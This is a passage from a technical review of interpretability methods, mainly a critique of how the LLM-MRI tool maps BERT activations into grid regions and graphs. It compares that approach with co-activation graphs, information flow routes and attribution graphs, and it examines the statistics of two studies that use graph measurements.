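A coloured cell therefore does not correspond to a set of neurons. All 768 neurons have a value for every document, whichever cell it falls in, so there is no part of the model that a researcher could switch off to test what cell *a* does. "True articles activate different regions" means only that true articles tend to have different activation vectors from fake ones. The map doesn't show whether the difference lies in three neurons or in all of them.

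Some conclusions in the literature depend on reading map regions as parts of the network. Pereira and colleagues infer from their graphs that different scientific fields activate specific neural substructures. Their maps can't support this, since two fields could occupy opposite corners of a map even if the same neurons produced every difference between them. Likewise, when abstracts on artificial intelligence and computer vision share many cells, the model represents those abstracts similarly, but the overlap doesn't identify a part of the network that handles both.

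With PCA, a user can recover what a cell means. A cell is the set of vectors whose two weighted sums, $w_1\cdot(v-\mu)$ and $w_2\cdot(v-\mu)$, lie in certain ranges, and the loadings give each neuron's weight in those sums. McInnes and colleagues point out that UMAP has no loadings and that its axes have no specific meaning, and they recommend linear methods such as PCA where interpretation is critical. A UMAP user could still average the activation vectors of the documents in a cell, subtract the corpus average, and see which neurons stand out, but LLM-MRI doesn't document a function for this. Gomes-Jr and colleagues plan to label regions with important words or concepts, which would describe the documents in a cell but not the neurons.

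The word "region" is even less clear in the current version. If the user keeps more than two dimensions, there are no cells, but the documentation still uses the term. The nodes of the graph can then only be the reduced dimensions themselves. With PCA, each node is a weighted combination of neurons, which is much closer to a part of the model than a square on a map of documents is.

### Maps that do arrange neurons

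Other methods produce the kind of map that LLM-MRI's description suggests. In the topographic activation maps of Krug and colleagues, each point is a neuron, placed near others with similar activity, and the colours show how strongly each group of inputs activates them. A coloured patch in these maps corresponds to a set of neurons, so a researcher can identify those neurons and ablate them.

Neil Rathi, Johannes Mehrer and colleagues (2025) built *TopoLM*, a transformer whose units have positions on a two-dimensional sheet during training. The model learns to predict the next token, with a penalty when neighbouring units respond differently. Clusters of units with similar responses form during training, and the researchers compare them with clusters in the human language system. Models such as BERT were trained without this penalty, so arranging their units on a map afterwards cannot reveal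 this kind of spatial order.

Like LLM-MRI, activation atlases arrange inputs, but each input is a patch of an image instead of a whole document. According to the *activation atlas* article, the image network runs the same neurons on each of hundreds of overlapping patches, so one photograph yields hundreds of activation vectors per layer. An optimization process makes the picture for each cell by gradually building an image that would produce a given activation vector. Building a comparable text for a language model is harder because text consists of separate tokens, which can't change in small steps as pixels can. Listing the documents in each cell would be a simple substitute.

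### What a UMAP layout distorts

A two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances between points in 768 dimensions. UMAP prioritizes short distances at the expense of long ones, as its formulas show.

UMAP discards most of the information about density. A document in a crowded area and one in a sparse area can have identical weights, as in the example with distances of 1 to 4 and 10 to 40. UMAP therefore spreads out the crowded area and shrinks the sparse one, and a set of near-identical articles can take up as much of the map as a set of very different ones. This makes the number of cells a category fills poor evidence of how varied its documents are.

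Gaps between clusters are unreliable too. For two documents with no link, the cross-entropy contains only the penalty $-\log(1-\nu_{ij})$. With $a = b = 1$, that penalty is 0.039 at a distance of 5 on the plane and 0.010 at a distance of 10, so moving distant documents further apart barely reduces it. The penalty also doesn't depend on how far apart the two documents were in the original space. A wide white band between true and fake articles shows that few links cross it, but its width doesn't measure how strongly the model distinguishes them.

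UMAP can also produce clusters from noise. McInnes and colleagues demonstrate this with points drawn at random from a solid cube, which have no real clusters. With a small number of neighbours, the layout still contained structure, an effect they compare to people finding constellations among the stars. More data reduces the problem. They also warn that the algorithm's approximations can give worse layouts for fewer than 500 samples. The full set of 1,500 abstracts is well above that number, but a layout computed from a single draw of 70 would be far below it. Pereira and colleagues don't say whether they computed a new layout for each draw.

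The settings $k$ and min-dist affect all of this. A small $k$ shows fine detail but tends to break the map into many small islands, while a large $k$ shows the broad arrangement but blurs the detail. Min-dist mainly changes how tightly the points pack together. Once a grid divides the plot into cells, tighter packing changes which documents share a cell, and therefore changes the regions and every count based on them. McInnes and colleagues call min-dist essentially aesthetic, which is true of a scatter plot without a grid.

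Two runs with the same settings also differ, because UMAP makes random choices when it searches for neighbours and moves the points. LLM-MRI lets the user fix the random seed, which makes a map repeatable but no more correct than the map from any other seed. McInnes and colleagues tested stability on a million blood cells with 17 measurements each. They compared layouts of random subsets with the layout of the full set and found UMAP considerably more stable than t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. Before each comparison, though, they shifted, scaled and rotated one layout to fit the other as closely as possible.

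Rotating the map, however, can change which documents share a grid cell. If the six documents in the example are rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise around the centre of the map, the distances between them stay the same. But when the grid is stretched over their new positions, documents 1, 2 and 3 share the top left cell, document 4 is alone at the top right, and documents 5 and 6 share the bottom right. The counts change from 2, 2, 2 and 0 to 3, 1, 0 and 2. A cross-entropy based only on distances is the same for both rotations, so the regions depend partly on an arbitrary orientation.

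Biologists use such maps to display thousands of cells by the activity of their genes, and have argued at length over whether the maps are worth drawing. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter (2023) argued in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* that reducing such high-dimensional data to two dimensions inevitably causes severe distortion. They fitted gene-activity data to the outline of an elephant and reported that the result scored about as well on their measures as UMAP and t-SNE maps of the same data. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak (2024) replied in *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room* that those measures were inadequate. They agreed that the maps don't preserve the original distances, but found that UMAP and t-SNE kept neighbours and cell types together far better than the elephant did.

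The reply partly supports using region maps. Documents in the same cell are often close together in the original space too, so it makes sense to read them and ask what they have in common. There is much less support for interpreting how the cells are arranged. Pereira and colleagues chose UMAP because they considered it better at preserving both local and global structure. McInnes and colleagues also think UMAP captures more global structure than similar methods, but they caution that it may not be the best choice when global structure matters most. Pereira and colleagues leave a comparison with PCA and SVD to future work.

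### The package's own check

The probe in version 0.2.1, which compares the full activations with the reduced ones, uses logistic regression for both of its classifiers. For two labels, a logistic regression computes

$$P(\text{true}\mid v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cdot v+c)}},$$

where training sets the weights $\beta$ and the constant $c$. The boundary between the two predictions is flat, which on a two-dimensional map means a straight line. The package repeatedly splits the corpus into training and test documents, with each label in the same proportion, and subtracts the score of the reduced version from the score of the full one. If the full activations score 0.90 and the reduced ones 0.84, the result is 0.06. A negative result means that the reduced activations did better, which can happen when a classifier with 768 weights fits the accidents of a small training set.

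A small difference shows that a simple classifier can predict the labels from the two coordinates about as well as from all 768 neurons. The difference is useful only alongside the scores themselves, because a difference of 0.01 could come from 0.91 and 0.90, or from 0.51 and 0.50, where neither classifier does noticeably better than guessing between two equally common labels.

The check doesn't show that the map is faithful in other respects. A reduction that put every true article on one point and every fake article on another would pass perfectly, even though it erased all differences of subject and style within each label. Passing also doesn't show why the labels are readable, since both classifiers can use a difference in length between true and fake articles.

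Failing the check isn't conclusive either. For example, fake articles might form two clusters with the true ones between them. The three groups would be visible on the map, but the score from the two coordinates would be low because no straight line separates true from fake.

The classifier also uses the reduced activations from before the package laid the grid. In the six-article example, a horizontal line at height 3 separates true from fake without error, so the reduction passes. But the grid puts document 3, which is true, in the same cell as document 4, which is fake, so someone who knew only the cells could label at most five of the six correctly. The user could test the regions themselves by predicting each test document's label from the most common label among the training documents in its cell.

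Two further tests need no labels. One measures how many neighbours survive the reduction. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of document $i$ in the full activations and $N'_k(i)$ is the same set on the map, the average share that survives is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

For 1,500 documents and $k = 15$, a random layout would score about 0.01.

The other test repeats the reduction with different seeds and counts how many pairs of documents that shared a cell still share one. In the rotated example, two of the three original pairs still share a cell. These repeats take little time. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on a laptop in 12 seconds for 1,440 images of 16,384 numbers each, which is slightly fewer items than the 1,500 abstracts but far more numbers per item. At that speed, twenty seeds for all seven hidden states of DistilBERT would take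 less than half an hour.

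## Linking regions across layers into a graph

A region map covers one layer, so LLM-MRI needs a further step to follow documents through the network. The nodes of the NRAG are the occupied cells of every layer's map. If $c_i^{(\ell)}$ is the cell of document $i$ in layer $\ell$, the edge between cell $r$ of that layer and cell $s$ of the next has the weight

$$w^{(\ell)}_{rs} = \#\{\, i : c_i^{(\ell)} = r \ \text{ and } \ c_i^{(\ell+1)} = s \,\}.$$

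The weight of an edge between two cells is the number of documents that fall in both, and cells that share no documents have no edge. Edges only connect cells in adjacent layers. Costa and colleagues let the user trim the graph by weight, for example to keep only the strongest connections. The output is a graph object for NetworkX, a Python library that can calculate density, modularity and other standard measurements.

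### Six documents over three layers

The six news articles from the previous example fell in cells *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *c* and *c*. Suppose those were their cells in layer 1, and that they fall in the following cells in two more layers.

| Document | Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | True | *a* | *a* | *b* |
| 3 | True | *b* | *a* | *b* |
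| 4 | Fake | *b* | *d* | *c* |
| 5 | Fake | *c* | *d* | *c* |
| 6 | Fake | *c* | *d* | *c* |

Between layers 1 and 2, the edges are *a*–*a* with weight 2, *b*–*a* with weight 1, *b*–*d* with weight 1 and *c*–*d* with weight 2. Between layers 2 and 3, the only edges are *a*–*b* and *d*–*c*, each with weight 3. No edge has documents with both labels, so the picture has orange and blue lines but no green ones. Cell *b* in layer 1 is the only node where the two colours meet.

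The weights add up to 6 both times. This is always so, because each document falls in exactly one cell per layer and therefore adds 1 to exactly one edge between two neighbouring layers:

$$\sum_{r,s} w^{(\ell)}_{rs} = m,$$

where $m$ is the number of documents. For the 1,500 scientific abstracts and DistilBERT's seven hidden states, the untrimmed graph has a total weight of 6 × 1,500 = 9,000, whatever the model does with the abstracts. Only the distribution of the weight can vary, from a single edge of weight 1,500 between two layers to 1,500 edges of weight 1. Small samples limit the graph further. Two ten-by-ten maps allow 10,000 possible edges, but a draw of 70 abstracts can produce at most 70 of them.

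Trimming can greatly change the graph. If the user removes the edges of weight 1 from the example, cell *b* in layer 1 loses both its connections, and the graph splits into two chains, one for true articles and one for fake. Cell *b* was the only region with both labels, so the trimmed graph looks more cleanly divided than the documents are.

Trimming by weight also favours crowded cells. If a document's cell in one layer were unrelated to its cell in the next, the expected weight of an edge would be $n_r n_s / m$, where $n_r$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of documents in the two cells and $m$ is the number in the corpus. In a corpus of 1,500, that is 60 for two cells of 300 documents each and 0.15 for two cells of 15. A cut-off at 20 would keep an edge of weight 40 between the large cells, although that is below the expected weight, and remove an edge of weight 10 between the small ones, although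 that is more than sixty times the expected weight. Dividing each weight by its expected value before trimming would avoid this.

The counts also don't show the full route of each document. Suppose document 3 moved to cell *c* in layer 3 instead of *b*. The graph would then contain the path *a*–*a*–*c*, although no document took it. The two articles from cell *a* in layer 1 both went to *b* in layer 3. A line from the top of an NRAG to the bottom may therefore combine parts of different documents' routes.

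### What an edge shows

The edges cannot show how different parts of the model communicate and influence each other, though Gomes-Jr and colleagues write that the graphs make it possible to investigate this. In the example, *b* and *d* have an edge because document 4 falls in both, but nothing passed from *b* to *d*. Layer 1 passed the document's full set of hidden states to layer 2, as it did for the other five documents.

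An edge can be heavy even when the layer computes nothing. Suppose attention and the feed-forward layer both add zero, so every hidden state stays the same. PCA would then give the same map twice, and each cell would have one edge, to its own copy in the next layer. The edge's weight would be the number of documents in the cell, which is the maximum possible.

A real layer adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If two documents' hidden states differ by a vector of length 1, and the layer's additions to them differ by a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to the first, the distance between the documents grows to $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. If the same proportion holds for every pair, each document keeps the same nearest neighbours, and a reduction based on neighbours will tend to group the same documents again. BERT normalizes after each addition, which complicates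 the arithmetic, but much of the earlier vector should still carry over. The architecture alone is therefore a reason to expect heavy edges between neighbouring layers, even before the model has learned anything about news.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) reports an extreme case in Llama 2, a decoder from Meta. At the first full stop in a text, attention and the feed-forward layers contribute almost nothing except in the first and last few layers, so the token's vector passes through the middle of the model nearly unchanged. A scan that recorded only this token would give a graph with strong connections through all the middle layers.

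An NRAG is more informative where documents that shared a cell separate or where separate groups join, but the grid may cause these changes too. In the example, documents 2 and 3 are almost at the same point in layer 1 but on either side of a dividing line, so their sharing a cell in layer 2 doesn't show that layer 2 brought them together. A user can estimate how many such false changes to expect by reducing one layer twice with different random seeds and linking the two maps as if they were neighbouring layers. If the real edges between layers 3 and 4 are no more scattered than the edges between two maps of layer 3, the graph is no evidence that layer 4 rearranged the documents.

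The positions of the cells can also mislead, because the package fits each layer's map separately. From layer 2 to layer 3, the true articles move from the top left to the top right, and the fake ones from the bottom right to the bottom left, but layer 3's map could be a mirror image of layer 2's. Flipping it from left to right turns the edges into *a*–*a* and *d*–*d*, so that no article moves. Neither PCA nor UMAP determines a map's orientation. *LLM-MRI*'s option to keep nodes in fixed positions makes it easier to compare the graphs of two labels, but does not make positions comparable between layers.

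### Edges from correlations

When the user keeps more than two dimensions, the correlations that version 0.2.1 of *LLM-MRI* uses as edges are Spearman correlations. Spearman's method replaces each value by its rank among the documents and measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of document $i$. Suppose one component of layer 1 ranks the six articles 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and a component of layer 2 ranks them 6, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. Two articles differ by one place each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/210$, or about 0.94.

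This avoids the problem of grid lines and keeps more of the activations after the reduction. But the weights are no longer document counts, and almost every pair of components has some correlation, so the user needs a cut-off. With ten components for each of DistilBERT's seven hidden states, there are 600 possible edges. If the components were unrelated and the sample had 70 documents, about eight of the 600 correlations would still be above 0.3 or below -0.3 by chance.

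The sign of an edge is also arbitrary. PCA can return a component or its opposite, and reversing one component turns a correlation of 0.94 into −0.94. A cut-off that keeps only positive correlations would then delete one of the strongest edges. Changing the method does not remove the effect of the residual stream either. If a layer added nothing, each component would still have a correlation of 1 with its copy.

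Horta and colleagues also use Spearman correlations to build their co-activation graphs, but each node is a single neuron, whose sign is not arbitrary. They record one value per neuron for each test image. Filters that scan the whole image give many values, so they average these, which they acknowledge loses information. They then correlate every pair of neurons, within and across layers, and keep correlations above 0.3. For MobileNetV2, which they used to sort images into ten classes, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, connecting about 2.3% of all possible pairs.

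The classifier's ten outputs are also nodes, which connects the graph to the network's decisions. An NRAG lacks this connection because "Fake" and "True" are the user's labels and play no part in BERT's computation. An algorithm that finds densely connected groups put the four vehicle classes together and split the six animals into two groups, which merged when the researchers set it to find fewer, larger groups. Correlations among the outputs alone might give a similar result, since a picture that resembles both a cat and a dog will raise both scores.

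A second test gives stronger evidence because it interferes with the network. Horta and colleagues removed neurons one at a time in order of PageRank, a measure that rates a node highly if other highly rated nodes connect to it, and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing the highest-ranked neurons first caused a strong loss in all three networks, while accuracy stayed high for longer when they started with the lowest. Ordering neurons by the total strength of their correlations was much less reliable. It worked for MobileNetV2, made little difference in a network for handwritten digits, and gave the opposite result in one for clothes. So a correlation graph can help find neurons that matter, but a neuron with many strong correlations is not necessarily one of them.

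Researchers can run the test because the nodes are neurons, which they can remove. In transformer encoders, Weil and colleagues found that the classifiers more often confused classes with similar patterns of correlation. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) builds such graphs for language models in general by correlating the activity of neurons while a model processes a text. As in a brain scan, such a correlation does not show that one neuron influences the other.

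### Information flow routes

Other graphs take their edges from the additions a transformer performs. In Ferrando and Voita's graph, each node is a token's vector at one of two points in a layer, after attention or after the feed-forward layer. The edges into a node are the terms the model added to produce that vector. For the feed-forward step, these are the previous vector and the feed-forward output. For attention, they are the previous vector and one term for each combination of a head and an earlier token.

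To rate the terms, the method measures how close each one is to the sum. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_k$, then

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. The importance of a term is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all terms, so the importances at each node add up to 1.

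Suppose a token's vector is (4, 1), one head adds (2, 1) and another adds (−1, 0). The sum is (5, 2), with a length of 7. The original vector differs from the sum by 2, the first head's output by 4 and the second's by 8. The proximities are 5, 3 and 0, and the importances are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

The algorithm starts with the token's vector after the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. It keeps each incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, moves down to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats the step until it reaches the input. A layer that added nothing would have an importance of 0, whereas an NRAG would show strong connections. But the second head in the example also gets 0, even though the sum would have been (6, 2) without it. The formula can therefore miss components whose main effect is to reduce something.

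The usual alternative is activation patching, in which researchers replace one activation with its value from a run on a different text and check whether the prediction changes. Patching measures an effect directly, but each replacement needs another forward pass. Ferrando and Voita compared their method, information flow routes, with ACDC, an automated search based on patching. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For a batch of 50 such sentences, ACDC took 8 minutes on one GPU, while information flow routes took 5 seconds because they need only a single forward pass.

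In GPT-2, the routes included the attention heads that patching had already identified for this task and several heads that are active in almost any sentence. These general heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The researchers also criticize patching because its results depend on the comparison text. For example, in sentences about a war that began in a certain year, the model has to complete the end date with a later year. If the comparison sentence has a year ending in 01, nearly the same heads are important, because the end date still has to be later. With a year ending in 00, the heads for "greater than" become less important.

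*The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how language models process different languages, uses both methods together. The paper notes that information flow routes have the advantage of not needing carefully matched pairs of sentences, but tend to find more general components and larger circuits. Researchers also had little experience with what the method should find in a given case.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays these routes interactively. The user enters a sentence and clicks on a token to see the important part of the graph for that prediction. Further clicks show which heads and feed-forward neurons contributed most and which words each one made more or less likely. In one example, OPT-125m completes the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the display shows that the feed-forward block in layer 10 makes numbers above 32 more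 likely. The tool supported GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and its developers tested it on models with up to 30 billion weights.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are awkward nodes because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore uses a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers while keeping only a few features active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The Anthropic researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

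If the transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers entirely, the result is only an approximation. For the 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers had left out the easy ones. To study one prompt, they add the missing part back as error terms and hold the attention patterns and the normalization at the values they had on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the connections between features become linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

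$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection through all direct paths. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input. If they are 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 4, and the feature is active if its threshold is lower than that. In an NRAG, by contrast, the weights add up to the number of documents. And unlike information flow routes, attribution graphs include negative contributions.

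One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output, through features that promote the first letter of each word. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects the attention patterns. The method freezes these patterns, so the graph leaves out any effect on them and can show that information moved from one token to another but not why.

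A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but this still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make a readable diagram, people then group similar features and name them, which involves a good deal of judgement.

The main objection is that the graph describes the replacement model, which might compute the same output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection and test it by changing the activity of features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Another problem is that error terms have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there unexplained. Each graph also applies to only one prompt. The researchers tried to read connections that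 hold for all prompts from the transcoder's weights, but many were hard to interpret because unrelated features interfere with each other. They had more success when studying how the model adds small numbers.

Two months after the paper, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models, with a browser display on the website Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI, also lets users change feature values and see how the output changes. It requires transcoders already trained for the model.

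### Choosing between the graphs

| Graph | Question it can help answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| NRAG | Which documents stay together from layer to layer? | A forward pass per document and a reduction per layer |
| Co-activation graph | Which neurons respond to the same inputs? | A forward pass per input and a correlation for every pair of neurons |
| Information flow routes | Which components contributed most to a token's final vector? | A forward pass per text |
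| Attribution graph | Which features led to this output on this prompt? | Training a transcoder once, then a computation per prompt |

The last two trace an output back to its causes, but a scan with LLM-MRI has no output to trace, so they are not direct substitutes for an NRAG of the fake-news corpus. A user could ask a decoder whether an article is true and trace the answer, but that would explain only one answer about one article, and the answer might be wrong.

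Computed edges can still help researchers compare categories of text when added up over many examples. Ferrando and Voita averaged the importance of every attention head and feed-forward layer in Llama 2 over 1,000 sentences each of web text, computer code, several languages and arithmetic. Some of the heads that mattered least for web text were the most important for addition, and the important heads differed between addition, code and languages other than English. This kind of finding helps answer LLM-MRI's first question, whether different categories of text activate different parts of the model. Because the parts here are attention heads, a researcher can test the finding by switching them off.

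## Comparing collections of text by graph measurements

Graphs with hundreds of nodes are hard to compare by eye, so users of LLM-MRI summarize each graph in a few numbers. In 2024, Costa and colleagues left for future work both this step and the question of how much can be learned about a model from such numbers. The current version of LLM-MRI calculates them, and two studies have used them to compare kinds of text.

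### The measurements

If a graph has $N$ nodes and $E$ edges, its density is the share of all possible pairs of nodes that have an edge:

$$d = \frac{2E}{N(N-1)}.$$

The degree $k_r$ of a node is the number of its edges, and the mean degree is $2E/N$. The graph of the six news articles has seven nodes and six edges, so its density is 12/42, or 0.29, and its mean degree is 12/7, or 1.71. Density is the mean degree divided by $N-1$, so graphs that differ in one often differ in the other.

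The strength of a node is the total weight of its edges. In an NRAG, each document in a middle layer's cell arrives along one edge and leaves along another, so the cell's strength is twice its number of documents. Since the weights between neighbouring layers add up to the number of documents $m$, the mean strength of an untrimmed graph with $L$ layers is

$$\bar s = \frac{2m(L-1)}{N},$$

which is 24/7, or 3.43, for the six articles. If two collections have the same number of documents, their mean strengths can differ only because they occupy different numbers of cells. The package also calculates the skewness of the strengths, which is high when a few nodes are much stronger than the rest, and the kurtosis of the degrees, which is high when a few nodes have extreme values.

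Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{(u,v)}(k_u-\bar q)(k_v-\bar q)}{\sum_{(u,v)}(k_u-\bar q)^2}.$$

The sums run over a list that includes every edge once in each direction, and $\bar q$ is the average of $k_u$ over that list. A positive value means that well-connected nodes tend to link to each other. For the six articles, the value is −0.86, because every edge joins one of the two cells in layer 2 that have three edges each to a cell with one or two edges.

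Modularity measures how well a graph divides into groups. If $W$ is the total weight of all edges, $w_g$ the weight of the edges inside group $g$, and $S_g$ the sum of the strengths of its nodes, then

$$Q = \sum_g\left[\frac{w_g}{W}-\left(\frac{S_g}{2W}\right)^2\right].$$

The squared term is the share of the weight that would fall inside the group if the edges joined nodes at random. Suppose one group contains all the cells with true articles, including the mixed cell *b* in layer 1, and the other contains the remaining cells. The edges inside the two groups have total weights of 6 and 5 out of 12, so $Q$ is 0.41. In practice, an algorithm searches for the division with the highest $Q$, and the number of groups it finds is another measurement. The package's list does not include modularity, but NetworkX can calculate it.

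The centre of mass is the package's own invention. Gomes-Jr and colleagues describe it only in words, as the tendency of a network's "weight" to lie in the early or late layers. The natural formula is

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, M_\ell}{\sum_\ell M_\ell},$$

where $M_\ell$ is the weight of layer $\ell$. But if that means the weight of the edges, the centre of an untrimmed document-count graph is always exactly in the middle, because every pair of neighbouring layers has the same total. $C$ can vary if $M_\ell$ is the number of nodes or edges instead, or if the user trims the graph. Counting nodes, the six articles occupy three, two and two cells, and $C$ is 13/7, or 1.86. In that version, a low value means that the documents spread over more cells in the early layers than in the late ones.

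### Medical students' answers

The first study came from a collaboration with doctors in Brazil, the Netherlands and China, who wanted to know whether a model's activations reflect the expertise of the person who wrote the text. Medical researchers gave Gomes-Jr and colleagues anonymous answers from an experiment on "illness scripts", the organized knowledge of symptoms and diseases that doctors use to reach a diagnosis. The team built one NRAG from the answers of students with high grades and another from students with low grades, then compared several measurements of the two graphs.

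Gomes-Jr and colleagues report clear differences in assortativity and centre of mass. They describe the research as in progress, and their paper charts the measurements but includes no statistical test. The chart compares two graphs, with one value per group for each measurement, so it doesn't show how much the values would differ between two random halves of the students. Choosing the clearest differences from a list also makes chance findings more likely. With seven independent measurements and a 5% threshold for each, the probability of at least one chance finding is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30%.

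Group size also affects the graph measurements. If answers landed at random on a ten-by-ten grid, 30 would occupy about 26 cells and 60 about 45. The larger group would have more nodes and edges even if its answers were no more varied. Gomes-Jr and colleagues don't report the group sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to group size.

### Three fields of computing

Pereira and colleagues presented the second, more ambitious study at a Brazilian regional database conference in April 2026. They aimed to use a model's activations for bibliometrics, the quantitative study of scientific literature. Their data consisted of 500 abstracts each from artificial intelligence, computer vision and digital libraries.

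For each field, Pereira and colleagues drew 70 abstracts at random, measured the resulting graph, and repeated this 1,000 times. They applied analysis of variance, a standard test of whether the averages of several groups differ, to six measurements: density, assortativity, mean degree, number of communities, modularity, and maximum degree centrality, which is based on the degree of the best-connected node. For each measurement, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the fields do not really differ, was below 0.001.

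The three fields differed most visibly in density, with a clearly separate peak for each. Digital libraries had the lowest density and differed most from the other two. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the graphs are robust descriptors of scientific fields and that the differences are not random noise. The p-values support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to.

### More draws are not more data

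Analysis of variance compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For groups with $B$ draws each, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{B\, s^2_{\text{means}}}{s^2_{\text{draws}}},$$

where $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the group averages and $s^2_{\text{draws}}$ is the variance of the draws within a group. $F$ grows in proportion to $B$, and a larger $F$ gives a smaller p-value. This is reasonable if each draw is a new, independent observation. Here, however, all 1,000 draws for a field come from the same 500 abstracts. Two draws share 70 × 70/500 = 9.8 abstracts on average, and a computer can make as many draws as the user likes.

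The effect is easiest to see with two groups, where the equivalent statistic is $t = \delta\sqrt{B/2}$. Here $B$ is the number of draws per group, and $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations of the draws. If $\delta$ is only 0.1, 1,000 draws per group give a $t$ of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.025. With 10,000 draws per group from the same abstracts, $t$ is 7.1 and the p-value is below one in a hundred billion.

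The test would even find differences where there are none. Imagine three collections of 500 abstracts, all sampled from the same field, and a measurement that behaves like an average over abstracts. If single abstracts vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the averages of the three collections vary by $\sigma/\sqrt{500}$, or $0.045\sigma$. Draws of 70 from one collection vary by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{70}\left(1-\frac{70}{500}\right)} \approx 0.111\sigma.$$

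With 1,000 draws per collection, $F$ would be about 164 on average. A p-value below 0.001 requires an $F$ of only about 6.9, which about 96% of such experiments would reach. Density is not a simple average, so the exact percentage would differ, but the problem would remain because the draws measure how much a graph of 70 abstracts varies within one collection, not how much a different collection of 500 would have changed the result.

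Pereira and colleagues give the opposite reason for the 1,000 draws. They say the draws avoid differences that arise only by chance from which articles were selected. The draws protect against an unusual set of 70 articles, but not against an unusual set of 500.

The separate peaks for density are better evidence than the p-values. Under the same assumption, the averages of two collections from one field would differ by about 0.57 standard deviations of the draws. Peaks two standard deviations apart would be more than three times that difference, which is unlikely to occur by chance. The density result may therefore remain significant under a proper test. The other five measurements are harder to judge because the paper gives neither a chart nor the size of the difference for them.

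A suitable test shuffles the labels over the documents:

1. Build the graphs with the real labels and calculate one number for the difference between the fields, such as the variance of their average densities. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Reassign the 1,500 labels at random, keeping 500 abstracts in each group.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with the new labels, including the draws of 70, and calculate the same number.
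4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.

If $K$ shuffles were made and $n_{\ge}$ of them gave a difference at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+n_{\ge}}{K+1}.$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Taking more draws of 70 makes each result less noisy but cannot by itself push the p-value towards zero, because the shuffled groups get the same number of draws. The model doesn't have to process any abstract again, because its activations do not depend on the labels. For the medical answers, the user should shuffle the grades between students, keeping each student's answers together.

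### What low density means

Pereira and colleagues interpret the low graph density of digital libraries as a sign of more restricted and specific terminology, and the higher density of artificial intelligence and computer vision as a sign of interdisciplinarity and overlapping concepts.

If the abstracts in a field use a narrow vocabulary, their activations should be similar and so fall in relatively few cells. Two extreme cases, each with 70 abstracts and seven layers of ten-by-ten grids, show how this affects density. In the scattered case, every abstract has a cell to itself in every layer. In the concentrated case, the abstracts occupy five cells per layer, and each of these cells has an edge to all five in the next layer.

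| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied cells | 490 | 35 |
| Edges | 420 | 150 |
| Density if only occupied cells are nodes | 0.0035 | 0.25 |
| Density if all 700 cells are nodes | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |

If only occupied cells count as nodes, the graph of the concentrated abstracts is about 70 times as dense as the scattered one. If empty cells count too, the scattered graph is denser, because both graphs then have the same number of nodes and the scattered one has more edges.

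The documentation of LLM-MRI describes each node in its example graph as "a single activated region", which suggests that only occupied cells count as nodes. If so, the low density of digital libraries more likely means that its abstracts were spread over more cells, suggesting a more varied field rather than a more restricted one. A user can check this by counting nodes. If every draw gives the same number, equal to the number of cells in all the grids, the graphs include empty cells.

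Neither interpretation is safe if the software computes a new UMAP layout for each field or draw. UMAP spreads out crowded points, so a narrow field could then fill as much of the grid as a varied one. Counting the different words in equal amounts of text from each field would be a simpler way to find out whether a field has restricted terminology.

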